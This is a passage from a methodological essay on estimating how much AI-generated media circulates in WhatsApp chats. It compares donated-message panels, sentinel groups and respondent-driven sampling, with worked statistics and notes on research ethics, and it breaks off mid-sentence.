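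Blurred pictures are still useful for most purposes. A poster for a political rally, for example, remains recognisable. But blurring removes important evidence for identifying AI-generated media. A face-swapped video differs from the original mainly in the face, where a detector or human checker would look first. Since the team deletes the unblurred originals, better detectors cannot recover this evidence later.

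The rule also favours popular items much more strongly than simple sighting does. With the same 0.5% coverage, the chances are as follows.

| Groups the item reached | Seen in at least one donated group | Seen in five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 92% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 56% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

If 4% of the items in a collection were AI-generated and each of those reached 500 groups, while every other item reached 1,000, only about 0.8% of the items in five or more donated groups would be AI-generated. A researcher who studied only the unblurred media would report about a fifth of the true share. If AI-generated items spread further than others, the researcher would overestimate their share.

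A larger panel raises the values in every row of the table. Lowering the threshold would too, but Garimella and Chauchard advise against going below five, because much of the content would then count as viral. Some alternatives protect privacy by doing without message content. The Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* reports that findings from the donation platform Dona rest on simple data, such as how often and how much people write. Such data cannot show whether a picture is synthetic. Xiao and colleagues instead propose analysing donated messages while they are still encrypted.

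### The 1% finding

The main measurement of AI-generated media in private WhatsApp groups comes from donated messages. In *Nature* in June 2024, Garimella and Chauchard reported on 1,858 viral messages from Uttar Pradesh, from August to October 2023. Fewer than two dozen, about 1%, contained AI-generated media. The researchers excluded text and audio, and their hand labelling introduces errors.

With 20 AI-generated items out of 1,858, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 1.7%. Clustering would widen it, to about 0.6% to 2.0% if the design effect were 2. The real design effect is unknown, but material of one kind can be very concentrated. In a later panel, Nemani and Garimella traced a high volume of forwarded sexual videos to six groups out of thousands (*Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*). The figures for that kind of content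 would have been quite different if one fewer donor had belonged to such a group.

*Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella's draft on the same three months, reports a lower count. Fewer than a dozen of just over 2,000 viral items from about 400 donors were made with AI, which is under 0.6%. The two collections presumably overlap heavily, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers more probably changed which items they included or what they counted as AI-generated. Either way, AI-generated media was rare in this material, and the percentage is not reliable to two digits.

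The donated items included synthetic pictures of a grand railway station, supposedly the new one at Ayodhya, and an image of Prime Minister Modi passed off as a natural phenomenon in Fiji. Donors had also received a meme mocking Gandhi's non-violence, a lip-synced video of a muscular monk abusing Muslims, heroic portraits of Hindu gods, and erotic or inspirational videos. Only some of these made a claim that a fact-checker could test, so a tipline would probably have missed several of them.

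Garimella found no AI-generated text in the draft's data, and could not say whether Hindi text generation was still immature or such text was impossible to recognise. Audio could be a larger gap, because synthetic soundtracks outnumbered deepfakes at India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit and a hand-labeller might not notice a cloned voice over genuine footage.

Garimella also argues that anything truly viral would have appeared in the panel because it circulates so widely. That holds only for extreme cases. If India had 50 million WhatsApp groups, a panel of 1,000 would cover 0.002% of them, and an item would have to reach 50,000 groups to have even a 63% chance of appearing. The estimate does not depend on this argument, because a sample can give a good estimate of the share of viral items that are AI-generated without containing every viral item, if the donors are typical.

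The more important limit is what the 1% is a share of. "Viral" here means that the message carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, and only about 1% of messages carry it. (The two figures of 1% are a coincidence.) If v is the AI-generated share of the labelled messages and u the share of all others, then

overall share = 0.01 × v + 0.99 × u

With v at 1%, the overall share is about 0.2% if u is 0.2% and about 5% if u is 5%, so the *Nature* count puts almost no limit on the share across all messages.

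The two kinds of message also differ in subject. Nemani and Garimella found that 2.05% of political messages were viral by the same definition, compared with 0.21% of greetings, so a sample of viral messages over-represents politics relative to greetings about tenfold. Such a sample suits a study of election propaganda, but it could contain very few AI-made devotional pictures and birthday cards even if they are common in ordinary chats.

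### Panels since the first count

The 1% figure dates from the autumn of 2023, when far fewer people had used an image generator and convincing AI video was scarce. During India's general election the following spring, Garimella said in an interview with Context, a news site, that "maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated", but no published count supports that estimate. Since then, the AI-generated share of fact-checkers' published work has risen steeply in India and Brazil. No panel appears to have published a count of AI-generated items for 2025 or 2026, so the 1% figure does not show the current level on WhatsApp.

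Researchers have kept collecting donated messages, but have mostly studied questions other than AI generation. In *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, Garimella, Nayak and colleagues (2024) classified 604 viral items from one Indian village and found a great deal of national politics. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues compared viral messages from private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia and found striking similarities. For the panel of 3,500 users, a professional fact-checker labelled 2,019 viral items for misinformation, hate speech and propaganda, but not for AI origin.

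Nemani and Garimella's design is the most useful for a future count. Their panel covered about 100 locations in Uttar Pradesh from April to September 2024, with 3,127 donors and over 5.5 million messages. They analysed 273,913 messages, made up of all the viral ones and a random 5% of the others. At least three people labelled each item in a subset of 16,379, reading it in its original conversation. The labels covered topics such as misleading claims, hatred, caste, religion and politics. A researcher could add a label for AI origin and estimate both v and u.

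A researcher estimating the AI-generated share from such a sample would first have to correct for the unequal sampling, because each non-viral message represents 20 messages and each viral one only itself. Suppose 5% of 56,000 viral messages and 1% of 218,000 others turned out to be AI-generated. The raw share is 4,980 out of 274,000, or 1.8%. Counting each non-viral message 20 times gives the correct figure for the chats, about 1.05%. The blurred faces would still be an obstacle in the non-viral messages, which make up nearly all of the weighted total.

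### Estimating how far an item spread

A panel sees only a few of the groups that an item passes through. Liu and colleagues estimated the rest from the times at which the same item appeared in different donated groups. They used perceptual hashes to match copies of pictures and videos, and assumed that a group probably got an item from another group that had received it shortly before. This gave them partial chains of transmission, which they treated as fragments of a complete tree. In the tree, each group passes the item to b others, and this repeats for h steps, so the item reaches

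number of groups = 1 + b + b² + … + b^h = (b^(h+1) − 1) ÷ (b − 1)

For each item, they looked for the values of b and h that would make the 2% of the tree seen by a panel most resemble the fragment they had.

Misinformation had an average b of 3.68 and h of 4.86, which gives about 770 groups under the formula, compared with about 170 for the unlabelled messages (b of 2.85, h of 4.50). Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as normal messages that also went viral.

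The absolute numbers depend heavily on the assumed coverage. With the researchers' reported values, the formula gives about 1,570 groups for misinformation at 1% coverage and about 310 at 5%. The ratio to unlabelled messages stays between 4.5 and 5, so the comparison is much more reliable than the totals. However, it excludes messages that appeared in only one donated group, so it does not show how most small items spread.

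If someone labelled the AI-generated items in such a panel, the same procedure could estimate whether they travel further or less far than other items. That would provide the weights needed to calculate a share of items and show which way the five-group rule distorts.

### Members who never agreed

One donor's consent gives researchers access to messages from many other people in a group. Donated groups in the Indian pilot had a median of 104 members and an average of 195. The 1,094 groups therefore had about 214,000 memberships, or more than 500 for each donor. Some people belonged to several groups, but almost none of the members knew about the study.

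Garimella and Chauchard considered asking every group member for consent but rejected this as impractical. Asking could also change how members write. The researchers instead rely on anonymisation, which keeps the messages but removes the identities. They concede that this does not remove every risk, and that European data protection law may require researchers to argue that their work is in the public interest. Garimella also acknowledges that donors may not fully understand what they consent to.

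Several group administrators interviewed for *Creating Group Rules with AI* felt uneasy about deciding on behalf of their groups and wanted members to give explicit consent that they could later revoke. Under that rule, a single refusal could remove a group of 200 people from a panel's sample, and the large groups where viral items circulate would be lost first.

### Why surveys cannot replace donation

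Asking people how often they see AI-generated media would be much easier than collecting donated messages, but it would miss the media they mistook for real. The questionnaire in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI content in social media feeds, clearly defines such content as anything made or modified with generative AI, in whole or in part. It then asks viewers whether they have come across a post that they "knew or suspected" involved AI, so someone fooled by a synthetic picture will truthfully answer no.

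Let e be the share of people who have received AI-generated media, s the chance that such a person answers yes, and f the chance that anybody else does so after mistaking something genuine for AI. Then

share answering yes = e × s + (1 − e) × f

In the imaginary network, exposure (e) is 35%. If 40% of exposed people (s) and 20% of unexposed people (f) answer yes, the survey result is 27%. Suppose exposure later doubles to 70% while better image models cut s to 25%. The survey result then falls to 23.5%. A survey can therefore show a decline while exposure is rising.

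Memory adds further errors, since few people could say how many pictures they received last month, let alone what fraction were synthetic. The questionnaire also invites respondents to upload a screenshot of the AI-generated content they saw. Researchers can check these screenshots, but they show only content that someone had already recognised or suspected was AI-generated, so they have the same selection bias as tipline submissions.

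## Sentinel groups and accounts

A sentinel is a group, account or phone that researchers choose for its position and watch continuously for changes. Epidemiologists track influenza this way, using a fixed set of doctors' practices that report every week how many patients came in with flu-like symptoms and send swabs from some of them to a laboratory. These reports cannot be used to estimate how many people in the country have flu, because most sick people stay at home. But the same practices report in the same way every week, so a sudden rise probably means that an epidemic has begun. A well-placed sentinel can also give earlier warning. Some health authorities keep chickens outdoors near mosquitoes and test their blood, hoping to find West Nile virus before people fall ill.

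Researchers can set up sentinels in messaging apps by using their own accounts to join groups through open invitation links. They can also recruit consenting members of closed groups where they expect fakes to arrive early. Sentinels don't need to resemble the population, as a volunteer panel is meant to, but they have to stay in place, whereas WhatsApp Explorer disconnects each donor after two months.

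### Change without level

Let k be the number of times higher the AI-generated share is in the watched groups than across all chats:

share in watched groups = k × share in all chats

In the imaginary network, 6% of deliveries to public groups were AI-generated, against 2% overall, so k, the ratio of the two shares, is 3. If the share in public groups rises to 9% and k stays the same, the overall share has risen to 3%. Like a tipline's reporting ratio, k cancels out of comparisons over time only while it stays constant. A party that opens hundreds of new groups before an election will change k, so sentinels need to be recalibrated with household surveys from time to time.

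A rise also has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose the sentinels find 10 AI-generated items in an ordinary week. If items arrived independently, the standard deviation would be √10, or about 3.2, and a week with 20 or more would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000 weeks. With a design effect of 4.8, as in the first section's example, the standard deviation is 6.9 and such a week would occur by chance roughly once every three months, often enough that people would soon ignore the alarms.

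### Finding and joining public groups

WhatsApp has no directory of groups, but anyone with a group's invitation link can join it, and administrators seeking members post these links on Facebook, Twitter and websites that list them. For *Jettisoning Junk Messaging in the Era of End-to-End Encryption* (2021), Agarwal, Sastry and colleagues searched for such links in November 2018 with 349 political keywords in several Indian languages and found 5,051 groups. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), Garimella and Eckles searched for the names of parties, politicians and religious groups, then discarded by hand the links unrelated to politics. Both teams collected the messages with a toolkit that Garimella and Tyson had tried out on 178 groups in *WhatsApp, Doc?* (2018).

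The search terms largely determine what the sentinels see. About 24% of the groups that Garimella and Eckles joined belonged to India's ruling party, the BJP, or to religious groups loosely supporting it, and only 5% to the main opposition party, Congress. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a flaw in their search or an accurate picture of who campaigns on WhatsApp.

In Brazil, a team led by Benevenuto built WhatsApp Monitor, which lists the most-shared images, videos, recordings and texts in public groups every day. Journalists and academics have also used it in India and Indonesia, according to First Draft's *Reporting on coronavirus*. A daily ranking is useful for choosing what to check, but it is a poor measure of prevalence because it leaves out less popular content. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) mentions that a Brazilian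 fact-checking agency examined the 61 most-shared images in such groups and found only 10% of them true. That share can't be generalized to all images.

Princeton's Digital Witness Lab used its tool, WhatsAppWatch, to study a much smaller and more local sample. Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) describes how Srishti Jaswal, a journalist living in the Indian town of Mandi, joined 20 groups through public links and administrators' invitations. Ten were openly political. Five did not look political but had party workers as administrators, and the other five shared local news, prayers and jokes. The lab monitored the groups around 22 January 2024, when Prime Minister Modi inaugurated a temple at Ayodhya.

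| Collection | Place and period | Groups | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Eckles | India, October 2018 to June 2019 | over 5,000 | over 5 million |
| Agarwal and colleagues | India, October 2018 to August 2019 | 5,051 | 2.6 million |
| Digital Witness Lab | Mandi, January to February 2024 | 20 | 8,169 |

The Mandi groups worked as sentinels. Daily messages in the political groups rose from 124 in the week before the inauguration to 234 around inauguration day, and in the disguised groups from 129 to 255. In the ordinary groups they rose only from 62 to 72. Twenty groups are too few to show how much propaganda circulates in a town of 26,000 people, but they were enough to show when it surged and in which groups.

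### Members inside closed groups

Researchers cannot use invitation links to reach the groups where a campaign plans its work, but a consenting member can give them access. For *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, Chauchard and Garimella (2022) studied about 40,000 images from 533 groups that party workers maintained. Donors to WhatsAppWatch choose which of their groups to share. Xiao and colleagues designed a system called Synopsis for querying such donations. A journalist can leave a standing query and receive a signal only when the number of matching messages in a day passes a threshold, but she has to know what she is looking for. Because Synopsis compares the meaning of texts, it could find the caption that circulates with a known deepfake but could not recognise a new synthetic picture.

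*AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) gives some idea of where to place sentinels. Gondwe collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups between February and June 2024. For closed groups, his assistants asked the administrators for permission and had them tell the members. One deepfake showed Donald Trump endorsing the uMkhonto weSizwe party. Gondwe traced it from a group of more than 500 people into five others, carried by three people who belonged to several groups. Members like these would make good sentinels, because one phone covers several groups and can capture a video as it moves between them. Gondwe's diagram covers only part of one video's spread, so it is only a hint about placement.

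Gondwe describes the groups as saturated with convincing AI-generated content, but he does not say what share of the messages were AI-generated. He reports that 41% of the messages flagged as false or misleading appealed to fear, but that figure does not measure AI use. Compton reports in *Princeton's Digital Witness Lab Will Investigate How WhatsApp Misinformation Affects Elections Abroad* that the Digital Witness Lab planned to examine whether AI-generated content affects the volume of misinformation. The lab's labels for the Mandi messages covered religion, parties and disinformation, but not AI origin. No monitoring project appears to have published a count of AI-generated items in watched groups for 2025 or 2026.

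### The 13% baseline

The best-known figure from public groups predates generative AI. Garimella and Eckles concluded that misleading images made up about 13% of all image shares in the groups they studied. From 1.6 million images, they drew 500 at random and added the 2,000 most shared. Three journalists judged each one, using a reverse image search and the surrounding chat. The researchers then weighted the results to correct for oversampling popular images.

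The figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The detailed estimates add up to 14% of shares and 12% of distinct images, while the abstract of the journal version of *Images and misinformation in political groups* gives about 10%, presumably because it leaves out images that fact-checkers had already debunked. More importantly, the journalists marked 42% of shares as needing a proper fact-check. If all of those were misleading, the total would be 56%.

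The 13% also includes misleading images of any origin. Old photographs with a false story attached made up about 34% of the misleading images, and memes with invented quotes or statistics about 30%. Only about 10% were doctored photographs, the nearest thing in 2019 to a deepfake, or roughly 1.3% of all images shared. If a new count in similar groups found that 13% of images were still misleading but half of those were made by AI, then AI would have replaced Photoshop and recycled photographs without increasing the misleading share. To detect this, labellers would have to record whether an image was made by AI separately from whether it misleads.

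A continuous record is more useful than a single percentage because it captures changes over time. In the same data, shares of the misleading images the team had identified passed 2,000 a day during the military tension between India and Pakistan in early 2019, but were roughly 800 a day during the election campaign.

### How far public groups stand for private chats

Public political groups include a substantial share of users but carry little of the traffic. *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) reports that surveys in India and Brazil found at least one user in six in such a group. In the data behind *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content* (2018), chats between two people accounted for 42% of messages and groups of more than 50 members for about 8%. Many of those large groups were probably private.

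Public groups also contain junk that private chats mostly do not. Agarwal and colleagues classed nearly one message in ten as junk, chiefly job advertisements and links promising rewards. A small number of senders posted it repeatedly, and the largest cluster of near-identical junk messages had more than 27,000 copies. Strangers cannot easily do this in a family group. If these senders began to illustrate their advertisements with AI, the AI-generated share would rise sharply in public groups but stay the same in private chats.

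The evidence for a connection between public groups and private chats is strongest for politics. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* argues that misinformation campaigns rely mainly on public groups, whose members then pass the material into private chats. Garimella and colleagues found that political content also reached non-political private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Text seems to cross more readily than pictures. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) found that 93% of a tipline's larger clusters of checkable text claims also appeared in public groups, but only a quarter of its picture clusters did.

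So public-group sentinels are reasonable for measuring political deepfakes but poor for measuring synthetic greetings, pictures shared among relatives, or cloned-voice requests for money. They could miss a large change. In the imaginary network, 14,000 of the 900,000 deliveries outside public groups are AI-generated. If that number doubled while public groups stayed the same, the overall share would rise from 2% to 3.4%, and the sentinels would not detect the increase.

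### When the sentinels find nothing

Suppose researchers draw 1,500 items at random from the watched groups and none turns out to be AI-generated. The share could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding none in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3,

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%

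If the true share were 0.2%, a sample of this size would contain no AI-generated items only one time in twenty. The Mandi groups together posted about 560 messages a day around the inauguration, so even a 0.2% share would have meant roughly one AI-generated item a day.

Because the items are clustered, with a design effect of 4.8, the 1,500 items carry only as much information as about 310 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 1%. The limit also doubles if the labellers recognise only half of the AI-generated items. However many items the researchers read, the limit applies only to the watched groups.

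### Releasing harmless test items

Sentinels miss most of what circulates, and researchers could measure how much they miss by releasing test items. They might make 40 harmless pictures, store their perceptual hashes, and ask volunteers in scattered chats to post one picture each. If the sentinels later see 6 of the 40, the estimated chance of detection is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. With so few releases, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 7% to 29%. If the sentinels also saw 30 distinct AI-generated items that month, the estimated total in circulation would be 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200, with a range of about 100 to 420.

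The calculation assumes that the test pictures spread the way AI-generated items do. A picture dull enough to be harmless is probably not forwarded beyond the first chat, while a deepfake of a minister goes through hundreds of groups. The detection rate for the deepfake would then be well above 15%, and the estimate of 200 would be too high. More interesting test pictures would narrow the gap but would be less clearly harmless.

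The Indian and South African projects described above recorded what members posted without releasing anything themselves, and their ethical clearance was for observation. MIT's ethics committee waived informed consent for Garimella and Eckles, whose WhatsApp profile identified them as a research organisation, and MIT's review board ruled the work of Agarwal and colleagues exempt. Gondwe's board accepted observation in open groups without every member being told. Tattle's checklist for such projects, *Responsible Data Collection and Sharing from Closed Messaging Apps* (2021), is more cautious. It warns that a link on a listing website does not prove that a group's members meant it to be public, and that a link found inside another group is even weaker evidence.

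Releasing a test picture raises an ethical problem because it goes to people who never agreed to take part, and they may forward it beyond the researchers' reach. Telling recipients that the picture is a test would solve this problem but spoil the measurement. An ethics board might accept pictures that make no factual claim, posted by volunteers to friends who learn the purpose afterwards.

WhatsApp's terms forbid bulk and automated messaging and unauthorised collection of information about users. Agarwal and colleagues state that their collection complied with the terms. A system that bans accounts based on behaviour alone could easily mistake forty releases from a few new accounts for spam, so volunteers would have to post by hand from their own phones.

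### When makers of fakes know which groups are watched

Openness about monitoring helps people who want to avoid it. Any member can read a research account's profile, and any administrator can remove the account. Agarwal and colleagues published their keyword list, which lets both researchers and propagandists repeat the search. Spammers removed from those groups were already changing their phone numbers to rejoin, and junk senders made nearly a quarter of all number changes in the data.

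If makers of fakes stayed out of the watched groups, researchers would lose their early warning first, but they would still see the most viral fakes later. Campaigns can use closed networks, which, as Columbia Journalism Review notes, already help them escape the attention of regulators and reporters. But makers cannot control where a video goes after they share it. Once it is popular, ordinary members will forward it into watched groups without knowing or caring who is there.

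Flooding, the opposite tactic, could make a fake or a party's support look more widespread than it is. It would take little effort. The busiest account in the Mandi groups sent 414 of the 8,169 messages, about 5%, so one equally busy account posting only AI-made posters would add about five percentage points to the AI-generated share. Counting each item once per sender removes simple repetition but not a stream of different posters, so researchers should also check whether a rise in the share remains when they leave out the busiest accounts.

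Researchers can guard against avoidance by keeping the full list of groups secret, though each group knows about its own observer, and by joining a few new groups every month. If the new groups consistently have a higher share of AI-generated media than comparable groups watched for a year, someone is probably avoiding the old ones. The comparison has to use groups of the same kind, because Mandi's groups changed their members, administrators and even names within weeks.

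## Respondent-driven sampling: recruiting users through their contacts

Sentinels can show that AI-generated media is becoming more common, but not what share of users receive it. To estimate that share, researchers need to know roughly how likely each person in their sample was to be recruited. In respondent-driven sampling, participants recruit people they know, and researchers estimate this likelihood from each person's number of contacts.

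Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, proposed the method for hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs. These groups have no list to sample from, and their members may be in danger if they admit to belonging. Few of them answer an ordinary survey, and those who do may not be candid. WhatsApp users also have no such list, but using WhatsApp is no secret, and a survey firm can find users by knocking on doors. The method is therefore more attractive for particular circles of users, such as members of closed party groups or the vigilante networks that donation projects struggle to reach.

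### Seeds, coupons and waves

Researchers start with a few members of the population, called seeds, whom they usually pick for convenience. Each seed answers a questionnaire and receives a small number of coupons, typically three, to give to acquaintances who also qualify. Each coupon has a serial number, so the researchers can track who recruited whom. Anyone who redeems a coupon answers the same questions and receives coupons to pass on. The seeds' recruits form the first wave, the people recruited by that wave form the second, and so on until the sample reaches its planned size. Participants earn one payment for answering the questionnaire and another for each person they recruit.

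Each participant also reports how many people in the population they could in principle recruit. McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, asked men in rural Uganda how many other heads of household they knew, were known by, and had seen in the past week. The men they recruited reported an average of about 12, compared with 109 for New York jazz musicians in an earlier study.

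Respondent-driven sampling limits how many coupons each participant can hand out, whereas snowball sampling lets participants recruit as many people as they like, so one sociable person could fill the sample with her own circle. *WhatsApp Explorer* rejected snowball sampling because it aimed to describe a broader population, and used quota recruitment instead. Respondent-driven sampling tries to make the sample more representative by pushing recruitment chains away from the seeds and then correcting for how many contacts each participant has.

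### The Volz-Heckathorn estimator

In a simple model of respondent-driven sampling, a single coupon passes from person to person, and each holder chooses the next at random from her contacts. Someone with d contacts gives it to any particular one of them with probability 1/d. If each person's chance of holding the coupon is proportional to d, the chance that it passes along any given tie is proportional to d × 1/d = 1 in both directions. Everyone is then as likely to receive the coupon as to give it away, so the chances of holding it stay the same from one step to the next. In the long run, a person with 40 contacts holds the coupon four times as often as a person with 10.

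Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, cancel this advantage by weighting each recruit by 1/d:

estimated share exposed = Σ(y ÷ d) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ d)

The sums run over all recruits. The variable y is 1 if the person received AI-generated media in the period and 0 if not, and d is their number of contacts.

Suppose a sample of ten contains four exposed people with 40 contacts each and six unexposed people with 10 each. The raw exposed share is 40%. The top of the formula is 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1 and the bottom is 0.1 + 6 ÷ 10 = 0.7, which gives about 14%. The four exposed people together have the same weight as one unexposed person, so they make up one-seventh of the total.

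A gap like this is plausible on WhatsApp, because people with more chats receive more media and are more likely to have received at least one AI-generated item. But the estimate is sensitive to small values of d. If one of the six unexposed recruits reported a single contact instead of 10, the denominator would rise to 1.6 and the estimate would fall to 6%.

### What counts as a contact

The estimator relies on four assumptions that are doubtful in messaging networks: contact counts are accurate, ties run both ways, participants recruit at random among their contacts, and chains are long enough that the choice of seeds doesn't matter.

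Indian donors to WhatsApp Explorer had 140 one-to-one chats on average, so a donor might report 140 contacts, or 600 if she included the members of the two or three large groups she donated. Researchers could define a contact as someone with whom she exchanged one-to-one messages in the past week, and ask her to send codes only to those people. If she posted a code in a group of 200, anyone there could use it, and her count of one-to-one contacts would no longer match the number of people she could recruit. Her phone could count those contacts more reliably than she could from memory. Bertoni, Szklo and Bastos (2026), in *Implementation of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, found that participants with more than five contacts tended to report multiples of five.

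A rule based on recent one-to-one messages would also help ensure that ties run both ways. Two members of a large group may never have noticed each other, and many people in a phone's address book never saved the owner's number. Even in Ugandan villages, recruiters had named only 30% of their recruits in their own first interviews. *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) discusses estimators for one-way ties. One of them works especially well when the sample is a small part of the population and the groups being compared have similar numbers of incoming and outgoing ties. Participants would struggle to report their incoming ties, since few people know who has saved their number.

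### Inviting the friend who forwards deepfakes

Few people choose at random whom to invite. Specialists consulted for *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Thunnissen, Buffel and colleagues, 2025) said that participants invite whoever they think will accept, because they are paid for each successful invitation. Participants who hear that a study concerns AI-generated media may well think of contacts who often forward it.

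If participants are twice as likely to invite an exposed contact as an unexposed one, and everyone's contacts contain the same mix of exposed and unexposed people, the odds of exposure in the sample double. A tipline's reporting ratio multiplies the odds among its tips in the same way. A true share of 35% would be estimated at about 52%, and weighting by number of contacts would not correct the error.

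In *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2026), Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues simulated the problem in networks of 1,000 people, 16% to 17% of whom had the trait of interest. With random ties and random recruitment, the Volz-Heckathorn estimator's typical error was 2.6 percentage points. When people mostly knew others their own age and strongly preferred to recruit certain kinds of contacts, the error rose to 15.3 points, almost as large as the share being estimated. Their best new estimator reduced it to 4.3 points.

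That estimator requires the number of each participant's contacts who have the trait. A participant can say roughly how many of her friends are men or are over 40, but not how many received a synthetic video last month. Researchers could still correct for recruitment preferences based on age or sex, but a preference for exposed contacts would be much harder to remove.

### How long a chain has to be

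Recruiters and their recruits often belong to the same groups, so a fake posted in one of those groups reaches both. Exposure would therefore cluster within recruitment chains even if recruiters ignored exposure when choosing whom to invite.

Suppose that everyone has the same number of contacts, that 87% of the people recruited by exposed participants are exposed themselves, and that only 7% of those recruited by unexposed participants are. These figures are consistent with a true share of 35%. If all the seeds are exposed, the share in wave t is

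35% + 65% × 0.8^t

where 0.8 is the difference between 87% and 7%. The seventh wave would still be 49% exposed, and it would take about 16 waves to come within two points of the truth. With a difference of 0.4 instead of 0.8, four waves would be enough.

Strong clustering also reduces the benefit of a larger sample. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (2015) shows that the error shrinks unusually slowly once clustering and the number of recruits per participant are high enough. If each participant recruits two others, the clustering threshold is a difference of about 0.71. At 0.8, quadrupling the sample cuts the standard error by 36%, compared with 50% in a simple random sample. Roch and Rohe (2017), in *Generalized least squares can overcome the critical threshold in respondent-driven sampling*, restore the normal rate of improvement in theory with an estimator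 that accounts for the resemblance between recruits. In their simulations on real social networks, it often reduced the error drastically and rarely increased it.

### Tests against known populations

*Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) tested the method on 85 real networks in which everyone's traits were already known. One was a network of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, mapped for a study of HIV risk, and the other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. On each network, Goel and Salganik simulated 10,000 samples of 500 people, each starting from ten seeds, and made all the method's assumptions hold exactly.

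The estimates were right on average but varied widely from sample to sample. The median design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, whereas researchers planning such studies had assumed less than 2.5. For the median trait, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

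For the imaginary network, in which 35% of users received AI-generated media, a simple random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With the two median design effects, the margin would be 10 or 14 points. Changes over time would be even harder to detect. Goel and Salganik calculate that detecting a fall from 40% to 30% requires about 350 people per survey with simple random sampling, and 1,750 with a design effect of 5.

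Weighting made little difference for most traits, because most were only weakly related to how many contacts a person had. It helped substantially for three traits in Colorado Springs, including drug dealing, that were more strongly related to the number of contacts. Exposure to AI-generated media is probably similar to these three traits, so researchers should use the weights.

McCreesh and colleagues ran a respondent-driven survey in 25 Ugandan villages, where an annual census listed 2,402 male heads of household. They started with ten seeds, offered soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar, and recruited 927 men in 54 days. The raw sample resembled the census in most respects, but men in their twenties made up 13% of the sample and 20% of the population. Some recruiters did not think of young unmarried men as heads of household. Wealthier men were also under-represented, probably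 because soap and salt tempted them less.

Weighting did not correct these gaps. Depending on the estimator and the sample size, only 31% to 37% of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the unweighted ones, and 50% to 74% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. McCreesh and colleagues concluded that the method is a form of convenience sampling, though possibly better than other forms. Their evidence comes from a single survey of men who had no reason to hide, and the method might well be less accurate for a stigmatised group.

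Statisticians have since worked on both the estimates and the intervals. Gile (2010), in *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation*, corrected for the fact that nobody can join twice. This matters when a study recruits much of a small population, but would hardly matter among a country's WhatsApp users. Baraff, McCormick and Raftery (2016), in *Estimating uncertainty in respondent-driven sampling using a tree bootstrap method*, estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tree of who recruited whom. *Neighbourhood Bootstrap for Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2020) describes a method that resamples recruiters at random, along with the people they recruited. Better intervals describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't correct for the young men missing from the sample.

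### Recruiting through the messaging app itself

No published study appears to have used respondent-driven sampling to measure AI-generated media in private chats. The nearest precedent is Bertoni and colleagues' study of e-cigarette users in Rio de Janeiro, whose participants could send invitation codes over WhatsApp. The researchers contacted the first seven seeds in August 2022 and later added five more. By May 2023 they had a sample of 330 people, and the longest recruitment chain had reached 21 waves. None of the seeds produced a valid recruit until the researchers doubled the gift card to about four dollars. The payment also attracted people who tried to answer twice, and their attempts were among the 156 of 508 that the researchers rejected as ineligible.

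Thunnissen and colleagues' Belgian survey of men who have sex with men did much worse. It needed 625 participants but recruited only 193, in at most seven waves, and its estimates depended on the seeds. More than half of the invitations got no response. The men were tired of surveys about their sex lives, and many people see sending survey links to friends as a kind of spam. In a Spanish study, *Implementation of web-based respondent driven sampling in epidemiological studies* (undated), some participants forwarded their own used link instead of the new one meant for their friends.

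Asking recruits to also donate messages would make the chains even harder to sustain. If each participant sends c codes and a fraction a of the recipients take part, each participant brings in c × a people on average, and the chain dies out unless this is at least 1. In the Indian trial of random recruitment for WhatsApp Explorer, no more than 15% of the people contacted donated. At 15%, three codes each would bring in 0.45 people per participant, and ten seeds would yield about 18 people, including the seeds. Six codes each would yield about 100. Friends may persuade one another more easily than a survey firm does, but the Belgian results are not encouraging.

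A questionnaire would be easier to pass on, but people can report only the AI-generated media they recognised. Donated messages don't depend on recognition, but WhatsApp Explorer collects them only from larger, active groups, so a donor who received synthetic pictures only in one-to-one chats would count as unexposed.

### From people to messages

Because the method samples people, it is best suited to estimating the share of users exposed, which needs only a yes or no from each recruit. Researchers could also estimate the share of deliveries from donated messages. If a is the number of AI-generated deliveries a recruit received and m the number of all her media deliveries, then

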